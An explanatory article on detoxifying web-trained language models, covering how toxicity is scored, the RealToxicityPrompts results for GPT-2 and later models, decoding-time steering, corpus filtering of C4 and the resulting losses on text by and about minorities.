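# Detoxifying language models trained on web text: data filtering, control during generation, and what each costs

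## Toxic text, controllable attributes and how both are measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by drawing from them, one small piece at a time. Developers train these programs mostly on web pages, some of which contain insults, slurs and threats. Without further treatment, a model reproduces some of that abuse, occasionally after an inoffensive prompt. Detoxification means any method that makes such output rarer, from deleting pages before training to checking sentences after the model has written them. These methods tend to make the model's writing less fluent or varied, or to make the model worse at handling the English of minority speakers.

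### Why imitation includes abuse

Models break text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, given the tokens so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text X of n tokens:

P(X) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise log P(X) for the documents in the pretraining corpus, the large body of text from which the model learns. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, personal data and buggy code as unwanted content that models also learn under this objective. The formula does not distinguish toxic text from harmless text. If a model gave insults a lower probability than they have on the web, it would predict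 web text less accurately, and training would raise that probability again.

Training data directly affect how toxic a model's output is. In *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) continued pretraining OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on toxic web documents in one run and on non-toxic ones in another, then had each version generate text without a prompt. The original model had a 33 percent chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. That chance rose to 93 percent after training on the toxic documents and fell to 9 percent after training on the non-toxic ones.

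Harmless prompts lead to abuse in the same way. The innocuous prompts that led every model in the study to produce toxic text tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of", presumably because what follows these on the web is often rude. Models newer than GPT-2 also have this problem. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) worked with newer base models (models that have been pretrained but not yet trained on how to behave), including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They kept only 1,199 especially provocative prompts from the same collection, because toxicity on the others was already low.

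### What counts as toxic

Most experiments in this field use the definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective defines toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1, which its makers have calibrated to represent the probability that the text is toxic. Researchers usually use 0.5 as the threshold.

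Perspective's definition of toxicity and its training data both come from comment sections, which matters when it scores machine-written text. Three of the researchers on the GPT-2 study rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand. They agreed with Perspective 88 percent of the time on the web documents and 80 percent of the time on the GPT-2 outputs. Perspective also overrates the toxicity of text that is written by minorities or mentions them.

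Hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, only partly overlaps with toxicity. "You drive like an idiot" is toxic but not hate speech. A calmly worded pamphlet against an ethnic minority's voting rights is hate speech, yet it may well get a low toxicity score because classifiers rely heavily on swearwords and slurs.

A collection of texts can be biased even when no single text is at fault. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, examined sentences from Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies much of the usual pretraining data. More than 20 percent of the sentences about white people described them negatively. One example, a plain news report of a racist assault by three white men, is unobjectionable on its own, but many such sentences together create a bias. The team therefore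 removed negative sentences until they made up at most 1 percent of the sentences about any group. The probability of "supremacist" appearing in a sentence about white people fell to 19 percent of its earlier value. The team did not train a model on the filtered corpus, so it is not known whether such a model would be less biased.

Fabrication means confident statements or references that the model has made up. A polite paragraph with an invented citation scores near zero for toxicity, so a toxicity filter will not stop it.

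### Controlled generation

Non-toxicity is a controllable attribute, a property of the output that can vary separately from what the prompt is about. Topic, sentiment and formality are others. *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song et al., 2023) defines the general task as producing text from P(Y | C), the distribution of texts Y given a condition C. For an attribute *a*, the aim is to sample text X from P(X | a), while the base model provides only P(X).

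One way is to draw complete texts from the base model and throw away those that lack the attribute. This is correct and can be very slow: if one text in a hundred qualifies, each usable text costs about a hundred draws. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, set out the alternative, which works token by token. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(xᵢ, a | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) = P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × P(a | x₁…xᵢ)

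Dividing both sides by P(a | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) turns the left side into the wanted quantity, the probability of the next token given the attribute. The divisor is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the list, and Bayes' rule takes this form:

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × P(a | x₁…xᵢ)

The first factor is the base model's own probability. The second is a classifier's estimate that the text, once complete, will have the attribute.

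Suppose that after "My neighbor is a", a model gives "teacher" a probability of 0.5, "moron" 0.3 and "saint" 0.2. A classifier estimates the chance of a non-toxic text at 0.9 after "teacher" or "saint" and 0.1 after "moron". Multiplying each word's probability by its classifier score gives 0.45 for "teacher", 0.03 for "moron" and 0.18 for "saint". Rescaled to add up to one, these become 68, 5 and 27 percent. "Teacher" is still two and a half times as likely as "saint" because the classifier scored them equally. If the classifier wrongly gives a harmless word a low score, the controlled model will avoid that word too.

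The second factor is harder to compute because the classifier has to score an unfinished text. An exact value requires a sum over every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens to go, there are about 10⁹⁴ of them. Steering methods differ largely in how they approximate this sum. Yang and Klein train their classifier on the beginnings of texts, each labeled with how the whole text turned out. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, predict the continuations with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text. With this model, the sum can be computed exactly if the classifier is a product of one weight per token.

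### On request, or by default

Yang and Klein describe their task as adding an attribute that is "not already built into P(X)". Developers can treat non-toxicity this way, leaving the base distribution alone and applying the condition when someone asks for it, or they can replace P(X) with a new distribution that already resembles P(X | non-toxic). The second option makes inoffensive text the default for users who ask for nothing in particular, though a novelist may still be able to ask for a villain's dialogue.

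Korbak and colleagues scored each sentence of the training data with a toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it, so the model learned both kinds of text and which tag went with each. When they generated text starting from the "good" tag, the samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, against 0.0141 for a model with ordinary pretraining. The tag is formally a request for non-toxic text, but it works as a default if the operator of a service inserts it every time and users never see it.

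### Where developers can intervene

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and Barrow, 2023) groups methods for reducing bias by the stage at which they act, and the same grouping works for methods that reduce toxicity.

- In the corpus, developers delete toxic documents before training or, as *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) proposes, have a language model rewrite them.
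- In training, they change the objective or add a later round, for instance on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
- In decoding, the step where the model chooses its output token by token, they adjust the next-token probabilities or the internal states behind them and leave the parameters as they were.
- On the finished output, they run a classifier or a blocklist of forbidden words over the complete text, and withhold it or draw another if it fails.

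It isn't obvious where to intervene. Korbak and colleagues argue that output filters miss a good deal, that it is hard to make large models forget what they learned in pretraining, and that deleting every undesirable document makes the model less capable. They therefore keep the undesirable text in the corpus and label it with tags. Their evidence, though, comes from a small model with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

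### The measures

Most of the experiments measure toxicity with two metrics from Gehman and colleagues. Researchers sample 25 continuations of each prompt from the model and score each one for toxicity. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

Both measures describe the worst case rather than the average. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had a toxicity probability of 0.48, but if every prompt carried the same risk, only 2.6 percent of its continuations would need to be toxic to produce that figure. Expected maximum toxicity also rises with the number of texts generated. With no prompt, GPT-2's was 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100.

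Loss and perplexity measure how badly a model predicts a text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token in the text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Suppose a model reads "The soup was cold" and gives the four words, in order, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4, and the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

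Researchers use perplexity in two ways. They measure a detoxified model's own perplexity on human writing to check whether detoxification has damaged its command of the language. To judge the fluency of what the model writes, they measure the perplexity of its output under another, usually larger, model. This second measure depends heavily on the settings. For GPT-2 Large with no detoxification, Saglam and Kalogerias report 4.13, while Weng and colleagues report 25.57. One reason for the gap is that Saglam and Kalogerias had the model pick its most likely token nearly every time, which produces very predictable text.

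Distinct-n measures variety by dividing the number of different n-word sequences in the output by the total number of n-word sequences. "The soup was cold and the soup was thin" has nine words, six of them different, so its distinct-1 is 6/9, or 0.67. It has eight two-word sequences, six of them different ("the soup" and "soup was" occur twice), so its distinct-2 is 6/8, or 0.75.

### Why a low toxicity score proves little

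A model that answers every prompt with "Have a nice day" would have a toxicity close to zero on both measures. Its perplexity would probably be low too, because the sentence is easy to predict. Its diversity score would show the repetition, since 25 copies contain 100 words but only four different ones, which gives a distinct-1 of 0.04. This works only if the words are counted across all the copies together, because a single copy repeats no words and scores the maximum of 1.

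Real methods show milder forms of the same thing. Weng and colleagues compared ways of detoxifying GPT-2 Large on 10,000 prompts:

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| Quark (reinforcement learning) | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.80 |
| DPO (training on preferred and rejected answers) | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.59 | 0.76 |
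| TRACE (decoding) | 0.187 | 0.026 | 27.51 | 0.87 |

The three treatments score nearly the same on toxicity. Quark's perplexity is much lower than the untreated model's, but Weng and colleagues argue that this is not an improvement, because very low perplexity together with low diversity usually means repetitive text. Zhang and colleagues suggest aiming for the perplexity of human writing instead. It is less certain how much the lost variety matters to readers. When Weng and colleagues had a GPT-4 model grade text from a different model, Gemma-2B, it scored diversity at 2.93 before DPO and 2.86 after, and rated the DPO text more fluent.

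Shorter outputs can also make a model seem less toxic, since an empty output contains nothing offensive. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that outputs became shorter after detoxification training and that some were empty because the model produced only the end-of-text token. The researchers searched for stock phrases and concluded that the model had not collapsed into a few safe replies. It also still wrote well-formed sentences of normal length.

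Results also depend on which classifier measures toxicity. Saglam and Kalogerias's method adjusts the numerical form of the prompt, over a few rounds, until Perspective scores the continuation below 0.5. With three continuations per prompt, it cut the share of the provoking prompts that produced any toxic continuation from 64 percent to 0.3 percent. But Perspective was also used to measure the result, so a very low figure was close to guaranteed. Their test with a different classifier, Detoxify, is more informative. At similar perplexity, their method still produced less toxic text than its rivals.

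## GPT-2 and the web pages it learned from

Before 2020, researchers who wanted to show that language models produce abuse usually made up their own prompts, either templates that named a social group or nonsense strings that triggered abuse. Gehman and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, instead built a collection of about 100,000 prompts from sentences that people had published. They ran five language models on the prompts, tried five remedies on GPT-2, and then examined the web pages that GPT-2 had learned from. Researchers still use these prompts, so the way the team chose them affects many later results.

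### Prompts from half a sentence

The sentences came from OpenWebText, an open-source replica of GPT-2's training corpus. The replica contains about 8 million English documents, each longer than 128 tokens, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a popularity score of at least 3.

Gehman's team scored sentences from this corpus with Perspective API and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, from 0–0.25 up to 0.75–1. They split each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. After they removed overlong and non-English text, 99,016 prompts remained, averaging about 12 tokens, and 21,744 of them were themselves toxic.

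This sampling makes the "non-toxic" prompts harder to complete without toxicity than the label suggests. Half of the original sentences were toxic but only 22 percent of the prompts were, so at least a third of the non-toxic prompts must be the harmless openings of toxic sentences. A prompt such as "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an" contains nothing rude, yet the most likely ending is an insult. The prompts are a fair test for an autocomplete system, which has to finish whatever people type, but a harsher one than a random sample of web sentences would be.

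Two of the five models were the same model, CTRL, run with different control codes. A control code is a reserved token at the start of the text that indicates what kind of document should follow, and the team used one for web text and one for Wikipedia. The other three were GPT-1, which was trained on books; the smallest version of GPT-2, which was trained on web pages; and GPT-3, which was trained on a mixture of web pages, books and Wikipedia. Each model produced 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. The team used nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest group of candidates whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, here 90 percent.

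| Model | Parameters | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 117 million | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web code | 1.6 billion | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 1.6 billion | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Model size made almost no difference to the scores. GPT-3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2 but scores nearly the same.

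### From 25 texts to one

GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts corresponds to only 2.6 percent of toxic texts if every continuation has the same probability p of being toxic, whatever the prompt and whatever the other continuations contain. The chance that all 25 are clean is then (1 − p)²⁵, which gives

1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.48

p = 1 − 0.52^(1/25) ≈ 0.026

About one text in 39 would therefore be toxic. For toxic prompts, the same calculation converts 0.88 to 8.1 percent, roughly triple the risk for a single text. This difference is hard to see from 0.48 and 0.88 because 0.88 is close to the maximum of 1.

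The figure of 2.6 percent is a minimum, because in reality prompts differ a great deal, which raises the average. In the most extreme case, 48 percent of the prompts would always lead to toxic text and the rest never would. The toxicity probability would still be 0.48, but 48 percent of all texts would be toxic.

A replication gives some idea of the true value. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) ran the same small GPT-2 with the same sampling settings but drew only one continuation per prompt, and found 4.2 percent of the texts toxic. They describe their prompts as non-toxic in some places and as a mixture in others. If they used the collection's mixture of toxic and non-toxic prompts, the simple calculation would predict 3.8 percent, close to what they found.

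### What the corpus contained

OpenAI also built GPT-2's corpus, WebText, from about 8 million pages linked on Reddit, during a period that only partly overlaps with OpenWebText's. According to Gehman and colleagues, OpenAI screened the pages with a blocklist of offensive Reddit communities and "bad" words. They ran Perspective over both corpora and found that 4.3 percent of WebText's documents (about 340,000 pages) were toxic, compared with 2.1 percent of OpenWebText's.

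Oddly, the corpus with the blocklist had twice the share of toxic pages. The team offers no explanation, though the different collection periods may account for some of the gap. The ranking also depends on the label, since Perspective flagged a larger share of OpenWebText for threats (5.5 percent of documents against 4.2) and for attacks on people's identity (5.5 against 5.0). The comparison shows that a corpus can go through a blocklist and still contain hundreds of thousands of toxic pages. It does not show that the blocklist was useless, because nobody measured WebText without it.

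WebText came without a record of where each page had been found, so the team looked for near-duplicates of its pages in OpenWebText, which lists its web addresses. At least 2.3 million documents, about 29 percent, appeared in both. The team then compared the addresses with published reliability ratings of news sites and with archives of Reddit posts.

At least 272,000 of the shared documents came from news sites of low or mixed reliability. At least 63,000 had been linked from communities that Reddit has banned or placed under quarantine, which restricts access to them. About 40,000 of these were linked from r/The_Donald and about 4,000 from r/WhiteRights. These counts are minimums because they exclude the roughly 5.7 million WebText documents that the team could not trace.

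Pages that users had shared in banned or quarantined communities were toxic more often than others, and so were pages from less reliable news sites (the rank correlation between reliability and the share of toxic pages was −0.35). Still, a link from a banned community is weak evidence about the page itself, because the corpus contains the page and not the discussion under the link, and people in r/The_Donald also linked to ordinary newspapers.

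Unreliable news is also a separate problem from toxicity, since a toxicity filter would not remove a calmly worded false report. Gehman's team did not test whether GPT-2 repeated claims from these sites.

### How much the data explain

The team had good reasons to suspect the training data. GPT-1 was the most toxic of the models, and 9.1 percent of the 100,000 sentences they scored from its training books were toxic. Training GPT-2 further gave stronger evidence, because the team changed the data and kept the model the same. On non-toxic prompts, further training on toxic pages raised GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.77, and further training on non-toxic pages lowered it to 0.23.

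When CTRL wrote without a prompt in its Wikipedia setting, its expected maximum toxicity was well below that of every other model, as one would expect of encyclopedic text. With non-toxic prompts, however, its toxicity probability was 0.44, only slightly below GPT-2's 0.48. The team called this surprising for a model "trained on just Wikipedia" and concluded that the prompt can strongly affect toxicity, whatever the training data.

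But CTRL was trained on books and OpenWebText as well as Wikipedia, according to the study's appendix, and the prompts came from OpenWebText. The Wikipedia code only indicates which part of the training data to imitate. When half a web sentence follows the code, the two cues conflict, and the model may well continue the sentence as a web page would. That sentence may even have been in its training data. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model trained only on clean text would behave. It does show that a code for a clean style can lose most of its effect when the prompt suggests a different one.

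Xu, He and colleagues (2022) suggested in *Leashing the Inner Demons* that GPT-2 may be more toxic than its corpus. Passages in their WebText sample had an average toxicity of 0.133, while GPT-2 Large's continuations of 5,000 short-story prompts averaged about 0.21. They attributed the gap to GPT-2's predictions, which are slightly flatter than the word frequencies in the corpus. Rare words therefore come up a little too often, and on ordinary prompts many toxic words are rare. Consistent with this, raising the nucleus sampling cutoff did not increase toxicity until the cutoff reached 90 percent, the setting Gehman's team had used.

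The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompts ask for fiction while much of the corpus is probably news. Fiction can be rude without any amplification, as GPT-1's books show. The finding about rare words doesn't depend on that comparison. It means that a stricter cutoff can make output on harmless prompts somewhat less toxic without further training. On toxic prompts, a stricter cutoff makes output more toxic, because rude words are then among the most likely.

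### Five remedies

Gehman and colleagues tried two remedies that involve more training and three that change only how GPT-2 picks its words.

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents from the least toxic 2 percent of OpenWebText. The control-token method continued it on a random sample of similar size, with a toxic or non-toxic tag in front of each document, and then put the non-toxic tag in front of every prompt.

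Vocabulary shifting adjusts the logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The team learned two numbers for each token, measuring its association with toxic text and with non-toxic text, and used them to raise or lower the token's logit by a fixed amount. Lowering a logit by 1 makes the token about 2.7 times less likely relative to any unshifted token. The word filter is cruder and sets the probability of every word on a public list of swearwords and slurs to zero. The last method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal states during generation.

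| Remedy | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.48 | 18.04 |
| DAPT | 0.59 | 0.23 | 18.57 |
| Control tokens | 0.84 | 0.44 | 18.91 |
| Vocabulary shifting | 0.80 | 0.39 | 19.00 |
| Word filter | 0.81 | 0.43 | not reported |
| PPLM (10 texts per prompt) | 0.49 | 0.17 | not reported |

DAPT more than halved the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, and GPT-2 predicted ordinary web text almost as well as before. Under the same simplifying assumption as above, the risk for a single text fell from 2.6 to 1.0 percent. Perspective both selected the training documents and scored the results, so some of the gain may reflect its quirks. The team also asked whether a model can ever fully forget what it learned in pretraining. After three passes over 150,000 clean documents, the toxicity probability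 on toxic prompts was still 0.59, which suggests that this training was not enough for GPT-2 to do so.

The control tokens did much worse than they did for Korbak and colleagues, who tagged their text from the start of pretraining. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the choice of documents could explain part of the gap. At the usual threshold of 0.5, about 98 percent of the documents in a random sample of OpenWebText would get the non-toxic tag, so the tag would carry very little information.

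The two methods that target words fail because a text can be toxic without containing any of the words they target. Barring every listed word lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43. After a prompt about "idiots", GPT-2 with vocabulary shifting produced "time for both of them to be stabbed!", which contains no swearword but scored 0.61 for toxicity.

PPLM has the lowest figures in the table, but they are not comparable with the others because they come from fewer texts per prompt. PPLM took 14 seconds per text, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Generating 25 texts for each of 100,000 prompts would have taken more than 400 days on one machine, so the team generated only 10 texts for each of 10,000 prompts. (*DExperts* (2021), a later comparison of steering methods, limits PPLM to 1,000 prompts for the same reason.) Fewer texts mean fewer chances to produce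 a toxic one. PPLM's toxicity probability of 0.17 over 10 texts would become somewhere between 0.17 and 0.37 over 25, depending on how much the prompts differ. On toxic prompts, its 0.49 would become somewhere between 0.49 and 0.81. DAPT's figures, 0.23 and 0.59, fall within these ranges, so we can't tell from these results whether PPLM or DAPT was better.

PPLM had two further advantages. The team ran it on a larger version of GPT-2, though that probably mattered little, and limited it to the ten most likely tokens at each step, which by itself reduces toxicity on harmless prompts. When Xu and colleagues applied the same limit to plain GPT-2 Large, PPLM lowered average toxicity only from 0.216 to 0.187 on story prompts and from 0.492 to 0.460 on the most toxic prompts. Their implementation of PPLM was about eight times slower than the plain model.

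None of the remedies reliably prevented toxic text. Gehman and colleagues found 327 prompts that led every model, treated or not, to produce at least one text with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more, and 1,225 that did so for every untreated model. At least a tenth of the 1,225 came from unreliable news sites or from banned or quarantined communities.

### Newer models on the same prompts

The 2020 scores are for models that few people use now, and later researchers have mostly tested newer models on the hardest prompts in the collection. Their results aren't exactly comparable with the 2020 scores, partly because Perspective has changed since then.

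Newer base models still produce toxic text on these prompts, but at very different rates. Saglam and Kalogerias generated three continuations per prompt and found that untreated GPT-2 Large produced toxic text for 64 percent of the hard prompts, Google's Gemma 2-2B for 59 percent and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B for 30 percent.

Post-training makes a larger difference. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) compared the base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the version Meta trained to follow instructions. The toxicity probability fell from 98.8 to 62.8 percent on toxic prompts and from 20.3 to 2.6 percent on non-toxic ones. This is presumably the share of prompts that led to a toxic text. They define it as an average toxicity score, which can't be right because 98.8 percent is higher than the average maximum score they report (0.84).

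In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave the same instruction-trained Llama 1,200 toxic prompts from the collection with a neutral instruction, and found that only 3.2 percent of its responses were toxic. Most of the gap between 3.2 and 62.8 percent could come from how the responses were counted. Kini's team counted single responses, and if each has a 3.2 percent chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic response in 25 is about 56 percent.

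Their main finding concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. These were often more toxic than the ordinary versions, even though the team scored only the final answers:

| Model | Toxic responses, neutral instruction | Toxic responses when told to avoid toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| The same, with reasoning learned from DeepSeek-R1 | 12.6% | 6.5% |
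| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 33.3% | 12.1% |

The pattern has exceptions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's output gave toxic responses 8 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the ordinary instruction-trained version. The result seems to depend on how a model is trained, and a later round of training may undo good behavior from an earlier one.

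Kini and colleagues tested only open models of up to 14 billion parameters. They also reviewed developers' technical reports and found no toxicity evaluation in those for GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6, so neither report has a figure to compare with GPT-2's.

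## Removing toxic pages before training: DeepMind's filtered models

Gehman and colleagues tried to detoxify GPT-2 after pretraining by training it further on non-toxic documents, but three passes were not enough. Removing toxic pages before training should work better, because the model never learns from them. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, tested this by training the same model on four versions of one corpus. The models trained on filtered text were less toxic but worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text by and about minorities.

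### The blocklist behind C4

DeepMind started with C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which Google researchers had made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. The Google researchers kept English pages with at least five sentences and removed placeholder text. They also deleted every page containing any word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list, which includes "sex" as well as slurs, was made to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions.

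Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed 30 million of 395 million documents. These made up 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text, because they were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, whatever its topic, which may explain part of the difference in length.

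The team sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms the team checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in deleted documents. In a sample the team read, 22 percent of the deleted documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or not sexual.

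The blocklist also affected dialects unevenly. It removed 42 percent of the documents in African-American English (AAE) and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English (WAE). The dialect labels are rough because they come from a statistical model trained on tweets, which may have mistaken some informal or pornographic pages for AAE. Still, labeling errors alone are unlikely to explain the sevenfold difference between AAE and WAE. AAE was already rare before filtering, and it makes up only 0.07 percent of the finished corpus. Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists on web data.

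C4 is nevertheless cleaner than WebText, GPT-2's corpus. Perspective rates 4.3 percent of WebText's documents as toxic but only 0.6 percent of C4's, though that is still about 2.2 million pages. The cleaner corpus made little difference when a model had a prompt to continue. DeepMind's model trained on C4 had a toxicity probability of 0.44 on non-toxic prompts, against 0.48 for GPT-2, and 0.87 on toxic prompts, against 0.88. The gap was large only without a prompt (0.16 for DeepMind's model against 0.33 for GPT-2).

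### Four versions of one corpus

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored all of C4 with Perspective and made three filtered versions by removing documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version for the same number of steps.

These thresholds are very strict. The strictest filter deletes a page with a score of 0.08, which by Perspective's calibration has an 8 percent chance of being toxic. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 removed another 131 million documents, at least nine in ten of which were harmless if the scores were accurate. Welbl and colleagues point out that content moderators would normally use a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, and that Jigsaw's own work to reduce bias in Perspective focuses on the higher scores.

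The table shows the results, along with those of a smaller model trained on all of C4. "Clean pages" are test documents with a toxicity score below 0.1, and "toxic pages" are those scoring 0.5 or more. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a narrative passage, which usually requires the wider context.

| Training data | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Loss, clean pages | Loss, toxic pages | LAMBADA accuracy |
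|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| All of C4, 417-million-parameter model | 100% | not reported | not reported | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

The mildest filter gave by far the best trade-off between toxicity and accuracy. It cut the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.28 and lowered LAMBADA accuracy by 1.6 points. Tightening the filter threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 cut the toxicity probability by only 0.03 more and lowered accuracy by another 9 points.

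The strictest filter raised the model's average loss across C4 to about that of the 417-million-parameter model, which is less than a third of its size. Perplexity rose most on toxic pages, from about 14 to 34. On clean pages it rose from 10 to 12, and the filtered model still did better there than the smaller one. The filter was meant to make the model worse at predicting toxic text, so the average loss overstates the harm.

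The result on LAMBADA is harder to dismiss, because the strictly filtered model scored 7 points below the small model even though it predicted clean web pages better. One possible reason, which Welbl's team did not test, is that LAMBADA consists of fiction. Novels contain a lot of rude dialogue, so a strict toxicity filter may delete an unusually large share of the fiction on the web.

### Rejecting outputs instead

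The team also tried filtering the output instead of the corpus. The model trained on the unfiltered corpus generated up to four continuations of each prompt, and a separate classifier scored them for toxicity. The output was the first continuation to score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.

The output filter reduced the toxicity probability to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and 0.31 on toxic ones, compared with 0.17 and 0.41 for the strictest training filter. The training filter had an advantage in this comparison because the team used Perspective both to choose the training pages and to score the results. The output filter used a different classifier, which the team had trained on the Civil Comments collection of online comments.

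Output filtering takes up to four times as much computation per text, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave it out. The two methods also work together. With an output filter, the strictly filtered model reached 0.01 on non-toxic prompts and 0.08 on toxic ones. Adding PPLM, the steering method from Gehman's study, did not lower either figure.

The standard test understates how well filtering works, because some of the remaining toxicity comes from cutting text short. The test stops each continuation after 20 tokens, sometimes in the middle of a word, and a fragment such as "ass" can trigger the classifier. When the team allowed up to 100 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.37 for the unfiltered model and 0.13, 0.06 and 0.04 for the filtered ones.

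### Human ratings and false alarms

Scores this low raise the question of whether people would notice the difference. From a pool of 49 annotators, at least three rated each of 300 continuations per model, with instructions adapted from Perspective's own. Their ratings fell roughly in step with Perspective's scores, so the filtered models really were less toxic. The annotators also found the text of every model about equally grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt, so the losses on LAMBADA did not show in passages of up to 100 tokens. (The work had a cost for them, too: 62 percent reported that it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text.)

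Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, however, annotators judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the detoxification became stronger. After the strongest treatments, most of the high-scoring texts were false positives. One praised a beer with a hint of fennel pollen (0.90), and another advertised lessons in double bass and bassoon (0.95).

This is partly because harmless texts make up a larger share of what a classifier flags when toxic texts are rarer. Suppose a classifier catches every toxic text and wrongly flags one harmless text in 200. If 50 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags those 50 and about 5 harmless ones, so about 9 percent of the texts it flags are harmless. If detoxification leaves only 2 toxic texts in 1,000, it still flags about 5 harmless ones, which are now about 71 percent of the texts it flags. A high score from the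 same classifier is then much weaker evidence that a text is toxic.

The errors were more common on some subjects than others. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1 percent of the unfiltered model's texts that scored above 0.5, compared with 30.2 percent of the strictly filtered model's. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9 to 11.7 percent. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged about a third to be harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear. Further reductions in the score might come largely from stopping the model from mentioning gay people.

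### Losses on text by and about minorities

Filtering had already moved the model somewhat in that direction. Welbl and colleagues compared the loss of each filtered model with that of the unfiltered model on the same Wikipedia sentences about different groups and the same tweets in two dialects.

The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and male actors almost equally well (a loss of 3.414 and 3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for actresses. Among ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, even though the unfiltered model had predicted these better than sentences about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68). So filtering did more than amplify existing weaknesses. It did widen an existing gap between dialects, as AAE tweets already had a higher loss than WAE tweets before filtering (5.53 against 4.77).

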